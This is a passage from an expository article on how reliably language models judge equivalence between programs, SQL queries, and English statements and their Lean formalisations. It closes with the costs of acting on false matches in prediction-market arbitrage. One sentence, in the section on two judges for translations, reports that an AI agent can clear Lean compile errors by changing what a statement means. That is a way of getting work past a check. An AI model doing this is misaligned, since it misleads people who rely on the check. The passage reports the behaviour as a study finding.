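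A lean towards "different" should reduce false matches, and o3-mini made few of them on the GPU pairs. But the non-equivalent pairs were easy to tell apart, because the researchers made them by sampling from different programs. In a harder test, they took an equivalent pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted one line that makes the chip's parallel threads wait for one another. Without that line, a thread can read data before another thread has finished writing it. o3-mini still called the programs equivalent, and did so again when the researchers deleted a different waiting instruction instead. It corrected both answers after a hint that such instructions were missing. Two examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a model can reject equivalent code that has been heavily restructured, yet accept a nearly identical copy that behaves differently.

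### Programs by different people, in different languages

Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, used contest solutions that people had written independently in C++, Java and Python. For each of 500 problems, they took three solutions in each language, two that passed all the contest's tests and one that failed. They counted a pair as equivalent if both solutions passed and as different if only one did. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for six of their nine models, averaged over the languages.

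| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, different | Two languages, equivalent | Two languages, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82 | 88 | 83 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 93 | 63 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 55 | 67 | 57 | 60 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38 | 67 | 33 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 5 | 99 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 2 | 100 | 1 |

Mistral and Llama judged almost every pair equivalent, while GPT-OSS missed more than a third of the equivalent pairs. A model's bias can also reverse between datasets. Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly all the nonequivalent pairs here but rejected nearly all the equivalent ones among EquiBench's GPU and assembly programs. One possible reason is that the contest prompts include the problem both programs are meant to solve, which may suggest that they do the same thing. Anyone who wants to correct for a model's bias therefore has to measure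 it on the same kind of text and with the same prompt.

Comparing programs in different languages was no harder for o4-mini than comparing programs in the same language. This may be because every pair contains at least one correct program, so a judge can answer by reading the problem and looking for a bug in either program, without comparing the two. A judge can rarely do this with two contracts or two requirements, because they rarely come with a third text that specifies what both should do.

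Both kinds of error were more common on harder problems. On same-language pairs, o4-mini answered "same" for 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of different pairs at the easiest level, and for 54.2% and 33.3% at the hardest. If half the pairs were equivalent, about 94% of its "same" answers would be correct on the easiest problems and 62% on the hardest. It was also more likely to answer "same" when two programs had a similar structure, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty and actual equivalence.

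#### When the answer key is wrong

Two programs can pass the same tests without being equivalent, so the answer key can be wrong. Sun and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs. Its answer changed between runs on 18% of the pairs, and it disagreed with the key in at least two of the three runs on 81 pairs. When asked to explain its reasoning, it matched the key on nine of those 81. The researchers then read the other 72 and decided that o4-mini had been right, and the key wrong, on 17.

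In four of the 17 cases, two programs the contest had accepted gave different outputs on some input. In the other 13, the problem allowed several correct answers and the two programs could give different ones, so both met the specification but were not equivalent.

All 17 pairs were marked equivalent in the key. o4-mini had disagreed with the key on 35 such pairs, so about half of its apparent missed matches were correct. Relabeling the 17 pairs as different lowers o4-mini's rate of missed matches from 9.7% to about 5%, while its rate of false matches stays at about 8%. Its slight lean towards "different" on this sample therefore came from errors in the key. Nobody checked the pairs on which o4-mini and the key agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

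The other 55 were real errors. In 21, o4-mini understood the general approach but missed a detail of execution, such as how a variable changes inside a loop. In 11, it misunderstood the language or a built-in function. For example, one program relied on a search function that may return any of several equal items, and o4-mini assumed it would return a particular one. In another 11, it recognised that both programs used the same kind of algorithm but did not compare them further.

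Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the key on 36 of the 72 pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 31. These figures don't measure the two newer models' accuracy, because the sample contains only pairs on which o4-mini had disagreed with a partly faulty key. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

### How often models misjudge queries

Mang and colleagues needed equivalent queries to find bugs in database software. If two equivalent queries return different rows from the same data, the software has a bug. They had a model write pairs of query templates and checked them with a prover, a program that can prove some queries equivalent. To see whether the prover was necessary, they replaced it with GPT-5.

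In a check of 20 pairs that GPT-5 had accepted as equivalent, one was not. With so few pairs, the true share of wrong acceptances could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Five of ten pairs that GPT-5 had rejected were in fact equivalent.

A precision of 95% would be good for many purposes, but it was useless for this one. When the researchers ran the whole system with GPT-5 as the judge, all of the first 20 bug reports were false alarms. Finding a single real bug in mature database software often takes thousands of queries, so even a few false matches among the templates produced far more reports than the real bugs did. (The prover wasn't infallible either, and during development the team reported ten bugs in two such provers.)

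#### The figure of one third

*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), a theoretical paper on comparing queries, gives a much higher error rate. According to its introduction, roughly a third of over 3,100 model-proposed rewrites of production queries in an industrial study returned different results from the original. The study itself, Narasayya and Chaudhuri's *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2026, reports something slightly different.

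Narasayya and Chaudhuri asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 to make slow queries faster without changing what they return. They ran each rewrite and discarded the roughly 32% whose results differed from the original's. This left 3,100 rewrites, so the total must have been roughly 4,600, with about 1,500 failures. About two-thirds of the remaining rewrites came from public benchmarks, and the rest from the databases of four Microsoft customers.

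The share of about a third is therefore correct, but it is applied to the wrong number. The share is also a minimum, because Narasayya and Chaudhuri compared each rewrite with its original on only one database. A rewrite that mishandles missing values would pass this test if that database had none in the relevant columns. The researchers also built a check that uses the database's own rules for transforming queries safely. It confirmed 37% of the rewrites and returned "unknown" for the others, some of which were correct. *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool that uses this check to verify rewrites.

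The 32% figure measures how often models fail to write an equivalent query, which is a different task from judging whether two queries are equivalent. The prompts also asked for large speed gains, which may have encouraged riskier changes. Still, the models were told to preserve the results, so a person who accepted their rewrites without testing them would have been wrong at least 32% of the time.

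### Searching small databases for a difference

Some tools automatically search for a database on which the two queries return different results. They use a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to check every possible database up to a certain size, such as five rows per table. If the results differ on any of them, the queries are not equivalent. If the tool finds no difference, the queries might still differ on a larger database.

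*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* gives an example of two queries that list the names of VIP customers. The first lists each name once, and the second lists a name once for each customer who has it. If two VIP customers are called Ana, the first returns "Ana" and the second returns "Ana, Ana". The queries always return the same result when the table has only one customer, so a search that stopped at one row would miss the difference.

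Other differences show up only with far more rows. A query for customers with more than 1,000 orders and a query for customers with at least 1,000 orders give different results only if somebody has placed exactly 1,000. The paper reports that in one set of tests for the tool VeriEQL, a fifth of the pairs for which the search had found no difference were not equivalent, and two of them needed more than 1,000 rows to show a difference. Another tool, SpotIt, stops at five rows per table. Its verdicts help to score models that turn questions into SQL, so any difference it misses makes a wrong query count as correct.

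The paper's main contribution is to work out when such a search can safely stop. For a class of fairly simple queries, any two that differ must already differ on some database with at most

2ʷ × |Q|

rows. Here |Q| is the number of times the query refers to a table, and w is, roughly, the number of columns whose different values can add repeated rows to the answer. In the VIP example, the query that repeats names refers to one table, and only the customer number can add repeats. The limit is therefore 2¹ × 1 = 2 rows, exactly the number needed. For these queries, a search that covers every database up to the limit and finds nothing does prove equivalence. The formula doesn't yet cover many common queries, such as those that calculate totals, so for those an empty search remains inconclusive.

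### A favourable result

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Functional Entropy*, where they tried to predict whether a model's code was correct without running it. They had a model write one program and then ten more for the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash grouped the programs it judged functionally equivalent. If there were many groups, the model that wrote the programs was probably unsure how to solve the problem.

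The researchers checked Gemini's verdicts by running the programs and found a precision of 93% to 97%, depending on the setting. The small entailment models often used to judge whether prose passages mean the same thing were nearly useless here, because they put most of the programs into a single group even when the programs behaved differently. On Python problems, ranking programs by the share of ten extra programs that Gemini judged equivalent to them placed correct programs above incorrect ones 83% to 87% of the time.

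The precision is less impressive when most pairs are equivalent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five models that wrote the programs, solved 91% of the Python problems. If its repeated attempts were about as accurate, two of its programs for the same problem would both be correct at least 83% of the time (0.91²). Correct programs for the same problem are nearly always equivalent, so a judge that accepted every pair of these programs would have a precision of about 83% or more. Precision could be much lower in a search where true matches are rare.

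The evidence is weaker for SQL. Bouchard and colleagues counted a Python or Java program as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, but counted a query as correct if its output matched a reference query's. Queries that treat missing values or duplicate names differently can return the same rows if the data contain neither.

### Comparing prose through programs

Prose specifications can borrow the test by counterexample if a model first turns them into programs:

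1. Choose the facts that describe a case.
2. Have a model write a program from each text, without seeing the other text.
3. Run both programs on the same inputs, including values on either side of every limit.
4. Show a person the inputs on which the results differ, and ask what each text requires there.

For the two refund rules, the facts could be the day a customer posts the item and the number of days it spends in the post. With posting days from 0 to 40 and 1 to 10 days in the post, a computer can instantly try all 410 possible cases. Correct programs for the two rules would give different results in 55 of them. The person needs to see only one, such as an item posted on day 30 that arrives on day 31. Deciding what each rule requires for that parcel is much easier than looking for a difference between two texts.

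#### Translation errors

The programs can also differ because of a coding mistake. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems but only 45% of the SQL ones. At those rates, if the two texts were equivalent and the errors independent, at least one program would be wrong for 17% of the pairs in Python and 80% in SQL. Not every error would make the programs differ, and newer models make fewer errors, but comparing a single program from each text is still weak evidence of whether the texts are equivalent.

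Writing several programs from each text helps separate the causes. Suppose a model writes ten programs from each of two texts, and all twenty are tested on the case of the parcel posted on day 30 that arrives on day 31.

| Programs from text A that give a refund | Programs from text B that give a refund | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | The texts differ |
| 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | One program has an error |
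| 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Both texts leave the case open |

As with the two clerks who apply refund rules, disagreement between the two sets of programs is evidence of a difference in meaning only if it exceeds the disagreement within each set.

Taking the majority result of five programs would also remove many random mistakes. If each program had a 91% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 99.4% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a model that misreads a text once will often misread it the same way again. Using different models would help, and so would having a person read the text whenever the programs disagree.

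#### Differences the programs cannot show

The opposite error is harder to catch, because nobody reviews a case on which all the programs agree. A model might treat "within 30 days" as a posting deadline in both texts, even if one of them later defines it as an arrival deadline. The programs would then agree on every input, and the texts would wrongly count as equivalent.

The choice of inputs can hide a difference too. The posting rule gives a refund for a lost parcel and the receipt rule doesn't, but a program that takes the number of days in the post can't represent a parcel that never arrives. Somebody has to think to include a value for "never arrived" in the list of inputs.

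Vague words cause the same problem. Suppose the programs for the two Cardi B contracts took a single input, whether she performed. Both would pay out if she did, and they would look equivalent because the input would already settle the disputed question of what counted as performing. With separate inputs for whether she danced, sang or played an instrument, the programs could distinguish a guest who only danced from one who also sang or played. Programs written from Kalshi's rules would probably give different results for the guest who only danced, because one line of the rules includes dancing and another excludes it.

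## Mathematical statements and their formal versions

Mathematicians can write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and many do so in the programming language Lean. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, as Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura explains in *Lean* (2026). If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is a theorem, and nobody has to read the proof to be sure of it.

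Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence the mathematician wrote. Both specify what somebody has to prove, one in code and the other in English, and a person or a language model has to compare them.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a Lean version that looks right but isn't:

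`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to write one would discover the mistake.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, a translator of Fermat's Last Theorem might correctly require positive numbers but add the condition that n is a multiple of 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the larger multiples follow because a⁸, for example, is (a²)⁴. Lean would accept a proof of this version, even though the added condition excludes three-quarters of the exponents.

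Many mismatches arise because Lean's definitions differ from ordinary ones in unusual cases. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero in Lean, so 0 − 1 = 0. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example n − m + m = n, which therefore needs the hypothesis that m is no larger than n. If a translator omits this hypothesis, the claim fails for n = 0 and m = 1, where the left side equals 1.

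*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean translation of a textbook exercise with an error that is hard to spot. The exercise asks students to show that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines an inverse for every square matrix, using the zero matrix for those that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the formal conditions without containing the identity. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10 for faithfulness. The other two reviewers gave it 5 and 2.

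### Two judges for each translation

Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

Compiling was weak evidence that a translation was right. With the full set of tools, a GPT-5.2 agent produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Access to Lean's error messages alone raised the number that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number accepted from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges also rose, from 9 to 76, because an agent can remove an error by changing what the statement means.

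The researchers tested the judges by comparing their decisions with human decisions on translations by the GPT-5.2 agent and by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic.

| Translator | Acceptances that people confirmed | Rejections that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 67 of 70 (96%) | 54 of 67 (81%) |
| Aristotle | 44 of 46 (96%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

The Aristotle statements were a random sample, so they also give an overall agreement rate. The judges agreed with the majority of three reviewers on 54 of 59 translations, or 92%.

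The figure for Aristotle's rejections overstates the judges' accuracy, because six of the 13 rejected translations had failed to compile, which made them wrong by definition. The reviewers confirmed only four of the seven that the judges themselves rejected.

The 96% depends on a majority vote. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of Aristotle's translations. All three reviewers scored 44 of the translations that the judges had accepted, and they unanimously approved 32 (73%).

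The two judges came from different companies, but requiring both to accept a translation was nearly the same as using GPT-5.2 alone. Across all the systems tested, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. In one case, both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a translation that wrongly required a series to converge absolutely, when the textbook assumed only ordinary convergence.

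### An older judge and newer translators

AI translation into Lean improved quickly in 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a May paper from Meta, which presented formal versions of 26 textbooks, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic produced a complete, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and experts concluded that it worked.

Zhang and colleagues kept the judge fixed while the translating models improved. GPT-5.2 graded translations by two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted translations of 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for translations it had written itself without tools. It rejected 54 translations that had compiled.

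Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed those 54 rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They found that only four of the translations were wrong. They attributed 32 of the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to textbook statements that were ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and seven to both.

Claude was partly reviewing its own work, and the same procedure had missed about one in six of the errors that people found in earlier translations. But if it missed errors at that rate here, there would still be only about five errors in total.

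This could have happened without GPT-5.2 becoming a worse judge. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones, regardless of who wrote them. The table shows the results this judge would get on 1,000 translations.

| Translations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Rejections that are right | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
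| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |

As the translator improves, fewer translations are wrong, so the judge's acceptances become more reliable. But the judge still rejects a tenth of the correct translations, so eventually most of its rejections are mistakes.

The arithmetic is the same as for precision in a search for rare duplicates, except that the rare thing is now an error.

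A fixed judge also limits the score a translator can get. In the example, even a perfect translator would have only 90% of its work accepted. GPT-5.2 accepted 87% to 88% of the two newer models' compiled translations, so they may already be close to the highest score possible with this judge. A benchmark that relied on GPT-5.2 could still rank weaker systems correctly if GPT-5.2 made mistakes at the same rate for each, but scores would barely rise as translators improved further.

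### What Lean can add to a judge's opinion

In November 2026, Che and colleagues published ProofPatch, a tool that helps people review Lean statements. They also tested how well an open language model, Qwen3.5-122B, could judge on its own whether Lean statements matched their English versions. It was right on 84.5% of the 1,487 statements for which it gave a usable answer. The reported figures imply that about 61% of the statements did not match, so always answering "no match" would have scored about 61%.

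Most of the statements came from ProofNetVerif, a collection of AI translations of textbook exercises. The judge was right about 90% of the translations it flagged there. On a set that Che and colleagues call graduate-level, it flagged 78 of 143, only 40 of them correctly.

The mix of right and wrong translations doesn't fully explain this drop. The published counts imply that the judge flagged at least 37% of the correct translations in the graduate-level set, compared with 14% to 16% elsewhere.

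The difficulty of the mathematics may not be the reason either, since the set comes from Zhang and colleagues' human reviews, and three of their four textbooks were for undergraduates. Those reviews covered all of the GPT-5.2 agent's compiled translations that the two judges had rejected, so the set probably contains unusually many borderline cases.

Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on graduate mathematics in *MathAtlas*, where they labelled 200 translations of statements and definitions from graduate textbooks. The open model gpt-oss-120b was correct about 85% of the time on two easier benchmarks, but only 61% on graduate-level statements and 76% on definitions. With examples from the same collection in its prompt, GPT-5.2 was correct on 80% of the statements and 86% of the definitions.

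ProofPatch also gathers evidence from Lean. It searches for a counterexample to the formal statement, checks whether the hypotheses contradict one another, and tests whether the statement still holds without each hypothesis. It found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47 statements, and people had labelled all but two of those as wrong translations. Both exceptions are false at n = 0, so their labels may be wrong.

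However, these checks found only about 5% of the wrong translations. Most of the others are true and consistent but have a different meaning from the original statements, like the version of Fermat's theorem for multiples of 4.

Showing Lean's findings to the judge did not make it more accurate. Overriding the judge when Lean found a counterexample or contradiction changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

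A correct translation can also become wrong later if somebody edits a definition it depends on. In 229 revisions of Mathlib files, ProofPatch identified 118 theorems that a reviewer should recheck. The text of 78 of these theorems had not changed, so a reviewer who compared only the theorems' text would have missed about two-thirds of them.

### Why mutual implication proves too much

Sometimes people have already checked one formal version of a statement and want to know whether another formal version means the same. Both texts are then precise, so Lean can check a proof that each implies the other. This test of entailment in both directions works well for refund rules, because two different rules will give different results for some parcel.

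Any two theorems are equivalent if the test is whether each implies the other, because both are always true. If P and Q each have a proof, a prover can prove "if P, then Q" by ignoring P and giving the proof of Q, and it can prove "if Q, then P" in the same way. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, point out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent by this test.

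*Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example of two statements that imply each other, 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. No one could confirm this in Lean until Anthropic completed a proof of the theorem, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes.

Testing equivalence by trying to prove each statement from the other produces more false matches when the prover is better. Yu and colleagues examined this with BEq+, an established program that looks for a proof in each direction using a limited set of methods. It accepted 94% to 96% of 50 unrelated pairs in which both statements were provable. On 2,236 pairs that people had labelled non-equivalent, BEq+ made two false matches with its usual methods and 16 when GPT-5.6 Luna helped search for proofs.

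Some researchers still define a faithful translation by mutual implication. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) require a formal statement to be provably equivalent to versions that competent mathematicians would accept. Under a literal reading, any theorem about circles would count as a translation of any theorem about prime numbers, because any two provable statements are provably equivalent. Their system caught 89.6% of altered translations, compared with 63.3% for a language model judge. But it allows only 30 seconds for each proof attempt, so part of its success may come from failing to find proofs of equivalence in that time.

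The same problem weakens one piece of evidence against GPT-5.2 as a judge. Zhang and colleagues report nine pairs of translations that it graded differently although Lean proved them equivalent. These differing grades are evidence of inconsistency only if the proofs relied on what the two translations had in common, rather than proving each one separately.

### Four allowed steps

Li and colleagues allow only four kinds of step in a proof that gets from one statement to the other. Under their definition, SemantEq, statements P and Q are equivalent if one chain of these steps leads from P to Q and another leads from Q to P.

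| Step | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | "If A and B, then C" becomes "if A, then if B, then C" | Yes |
| Rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" from the library | "n is odd" becomes "n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2" | Yes |
| Change of variables | A claim about every natural number x becomes a claim about every y + 1 | Not always: here the new claim leaves out 0 |
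| Weakening | "A and B" becomes "A" | Not always |

The steps are meant to rephrase, specialise or weaken a statement without proving anything new. "5 is prime" cannot be rephrased into a claim about the square root of 2, so a prover that uses the steps only as intended cannot connect the two statements.

The definition has a loophole because some equations in the library hold only under a condition, and proving that condition can bring in unrelated facts. Li and colleagues' programs therefore make extra checks. One check removes the starting statement and rejects the proof if it still works.

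Requiring a chain in each direction also catches a dropped hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis to a theorem weakens it, so a chain leads from the version without the hypothesis to the version with it, but usually not back. A one-way result shows which statement is stronger, as it does when one refund rule is a subset of another.

#### Precision and recall

Li and colleagues first wrote a program that searches for chains without using a language model. They tested it on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, 369 of which they had labeled equivalent. The program accepted 242 pairs, all of them equivalent, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 65.6%. BEq+ had a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 61.8%.

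None of the 242 accepted matches was wrong, but the true share of false matches could still be as high as about 1.2%. Li and colleagues know of one false match outside the test set. When they gave the program almost nine times as much computing time, it found at most three more matches. Many of the matches it misses require a step it cannot take, such as constructing a new mathematical object.

The labels deserve some caution. Li and colleagues changed the labels of 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "non-equivalent", which raised their program's recall from 51.4% to 65.6%. They had reviewed 88 of those pairs because their own programs failed to match the two statements. Reviewing mainly the pairs a program missed can raise the program's recall but will rarely lower its precision.

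Still, too many pairs seem to have been labelled "equivalent" originally. Yu and colleagues separately audited all 1,127 pairs with that label in the full collection and disagreed with 340 of the labels, or 30%. Li and colleagues had changed 22% of the "equivalent" labels in their test set.

#### A language model as the prover

Li and colleagues then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 511 pairs that people had originally labelled equivalent, 104 of which were non-equivalent after the relabelling. The model proved both directions for 43 of the 104 when the prompt invited shortcuts, and for 45 when the prompt set no restrictions on the proof. Every proof was valid, but taking the proofs as evidence of equal meaning would have produced false matches for about two in five of the 104 pairs.

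Another program then accepted each finished proof only if its steps followed the rules. With the best prompt, it confirmed 81% of the 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 65% for the search program. It accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since Li and colleagues had chosen 88 of those pairs for review partly because this same program had not confirmed them in both directions.

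### A stricter definition

Yu and colleagues compare the parts of two statements instead of restricting the steps that lead from one to the other. Under their definition, the two statements' assumptions must be equivalent, and so must their conclusions, with the same matching of variables for both. If neither statement has assumptions, the two sides of each equation or inequality must match. Fermat's Last Theorem has an assumption about n and 1 + 1 = 2 has none, so they are not equivalent under this definition.

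The two definitions give different results for ordinary rewordings. For example, "if n² is odd, then n is odd" has the same logical content as "if n is not odd, then n² is not odd". These statements are equivalent under SemantEq's definition, which allows logical rearrangement, but not under Yu and colleagues' definition, because the assumption and the conclusion have changed places.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a proof settles a conjecture should accept the reworded version, because a proof of either statement proves the other by logic alone. The change might matter to someone checking how closely a translation follows a textbook.

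Yu and colleagues' program confirmed 57% to 59% of the 787 pairs that their own audit had found equivalent. It certified another 32% as non-equivalent, mostly because its strict definition of equivalence rules out some faithful rewordings. Two statements that the program certifies as non-equivalent therefore differ in structure but may still mean the same thing.

Yu and colleagues also tested LeanScorer, a method that combines a language model's scores for the parts of a statement. It accepted only 4% of the 50 unrelated pairs, but 42% of another 50 pairs in which a small edit had changed the meaning, for example by requiring a group's operation to be commutative. Yu and colleagues' own program accepted none of the 100 pairs. The language model usually detected a change of subject, which BEq+ could not do, but it often missed a single altered condition in an otherwise matching statement.

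### When a result rests on its formal statement

SemantEq and its rival both need a formal version that people already trust, and a new theorem rarely has one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code does not state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but anyone who assumed that Lean code meant a checked main theorem would be wrong in those cases.

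One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself.

A similar difference arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers presenting a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. A single counterexample would disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. But the papers also state that there are infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out.

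A written argument can differ from its formal version even when both reach the same theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The Lean proof still establishes its formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written argument, which other mathematicians will read and build on, is correct.

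Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result covers every possible text, so it gives no estimate of how often a translator will fail on an ordinary one.

Just reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that concern the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

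Buzzard considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not have accepted a proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove, and somebody would have to read the definitions to find the mistake.

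## What a false match costs when a system acts on it

A trading program or a customer service system often has to act within seconds on a verdict that may be wrong, whereas a mathematician who doubts a formal statement can wait until somebody has read the definitions. Whether the system should act on the verdict depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of error would do.

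### The threshold for acting

Suppose an agent gains G by acting on a true match and loses L by acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the match is true, the expected result of acting is pG − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if

p > L ÷ (L + G).

If acting on a false match does as much harm as acting on a true one does good, the agent should act whenever the match is more likely to be true than false. If it does 99 times as much harm, the agent should act only when the match is more than 99% likely to be true.

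The rule needs the probability for the pair at hand, which can be far from the judge's precision on a test set.

### A hedged bet

Suppose a language model judges that contracts A and B, on different prediction markets, mean the same thing. A yes share in A costs 40 cents and a no share in B costs 56 cents. A trader who buys both pays 96 cents and expects a dollar back whatever happens.

| A resolves to | B resolves to | Yes share in A pays | No share in B pays | Profit |
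|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | $1 | $0 | 4 cents |
| no | no | $0 | $1 | 4 cents |
| yes | no | $1 | $1 | $1.04 |
| no | yes | $0 | $0 | −96 cents |

If every false match ended in the last row, G would be 4 cents and L would be 96 cents, so the trader would need to be more than 96% sure of the match. More generally, let b be the chance of the last row and g the chance of the row above it. The expected profit in dollars is

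0.04 − b + g.

A 4% chance of the bad divergence removes the whole expected profit if good divergences are ignored. The prices are a reason to doubt that good divergences would make up for the bad ones. Suppose A is the narrower contract, so that B resolves to yes whenever A does and sometimes when A doesn't. A yes share in A should then be cheaper than one in B. If the 4-cent difference exactly matches the chance that only B resolves to yes, both prices are fair, and the bet the trader took for a bargain has no expected profit.

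When one event implies another but not the reverse, it is safe to bet on the broader event and against the narrower one. Gebele and Matthes give the example of buying yes on a Republican winning the 2028 US presidential election and no on J.D. Vance winning it. They describe the payoff as exactly one dollar, but it is two dollars if another Republican wins. The opposite bet, yes on Vance and no on a Republican, would pay nothing in that case. If a judge reports only "same", a trader can't tell from the verdict which bet is safe.

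Real margins are often thinner than 4 cents. Quantcha's *My latest complaint about France*, a post on a trading firm's blog, gives prices for a bet on the 2026 World Cup of 17.8 cents for yes on Polymarket and 81.4 cents for no on Kalshi. Buying both costs 99.2 cents, which leaves a profit of 0.8 cents before fees and locks up the money for over six weeks. A 0.8% chance that the markets resolve differently and both bets lose would cancel the expected profit. Gebele and Matthes found typical gaps of 2% to 4% between matched markets, for which the break-even chance is also 2% to 4%.

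The payoff can also be an amount between those in the table. On the Cardi B contracts, Kalshi settled yes at 26 cents and no at 74 cents. A trader with yes on Kalshi and no on Polymarket would have received 26 cents, while the opposite bet would have paid $1.74.

Most false matches lose less than the 96 cents used to calculate the 96% threshold, because two contracts with different rules can still resolve the same way. Suppose a false match pays nothing a quarter of the time and a dollar otherwise. Its average loss is 21 cents (a quarter of 96 cents, minus three-quarters of the 4-cent profit), and the threshold falls to 21 ÷ (21 + 4), or 84%.

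### Why bargains contain more false matches

A trader bets only on matches with a large enough price gap between the two contracts. False matches are more likely to have such a gap, since there is less reason for different contracts to trade at the same price.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of a system's matches are false, and a large price gap appears in 60% of the false matches and 10% of the true ones.

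| | All matches | Matches with a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| True | 950 | 95 |
| False | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

Of the 125 pairs worth trading, 30 (24%) are false matches. The judge has made no new errors, but its precision on these pairs is 76%, compared with 95% overall. With the 84% threshold from the last example, a trader who relied on the overall figure would expect to make 2.75 cents on each 96-cent bet but would lose 2 cents on average.

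To find the relevant error rate, someone would have to label a sample of the pairs the trader is about to trade. A random sample of all matches would give 5% no matter how large it was.

*The Sweet Lure of Prediction Arb*, a blog post by the developer Сhekers, describes what looks like an extreme case. For a basketball game between New York and Chicago, yes cost 21.0 cents on Kalshi and the supposedly opposite no cost 22.3 cents on another platform. The post calls this "a literal free money glitch" that would turn $47,000 into $109,000. But the prices would also make sense if both shares were bets on the same team, with "yes" standing for one team on Kalshi and for the other team elsewhere. The two shares together would then pay two dollars or nothing, and most likely nothing. This is a guess, since the post doesn't give the rules of either contract, but a combined price 57 cents below the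 expected one-dollar payout is a good reason to check them.

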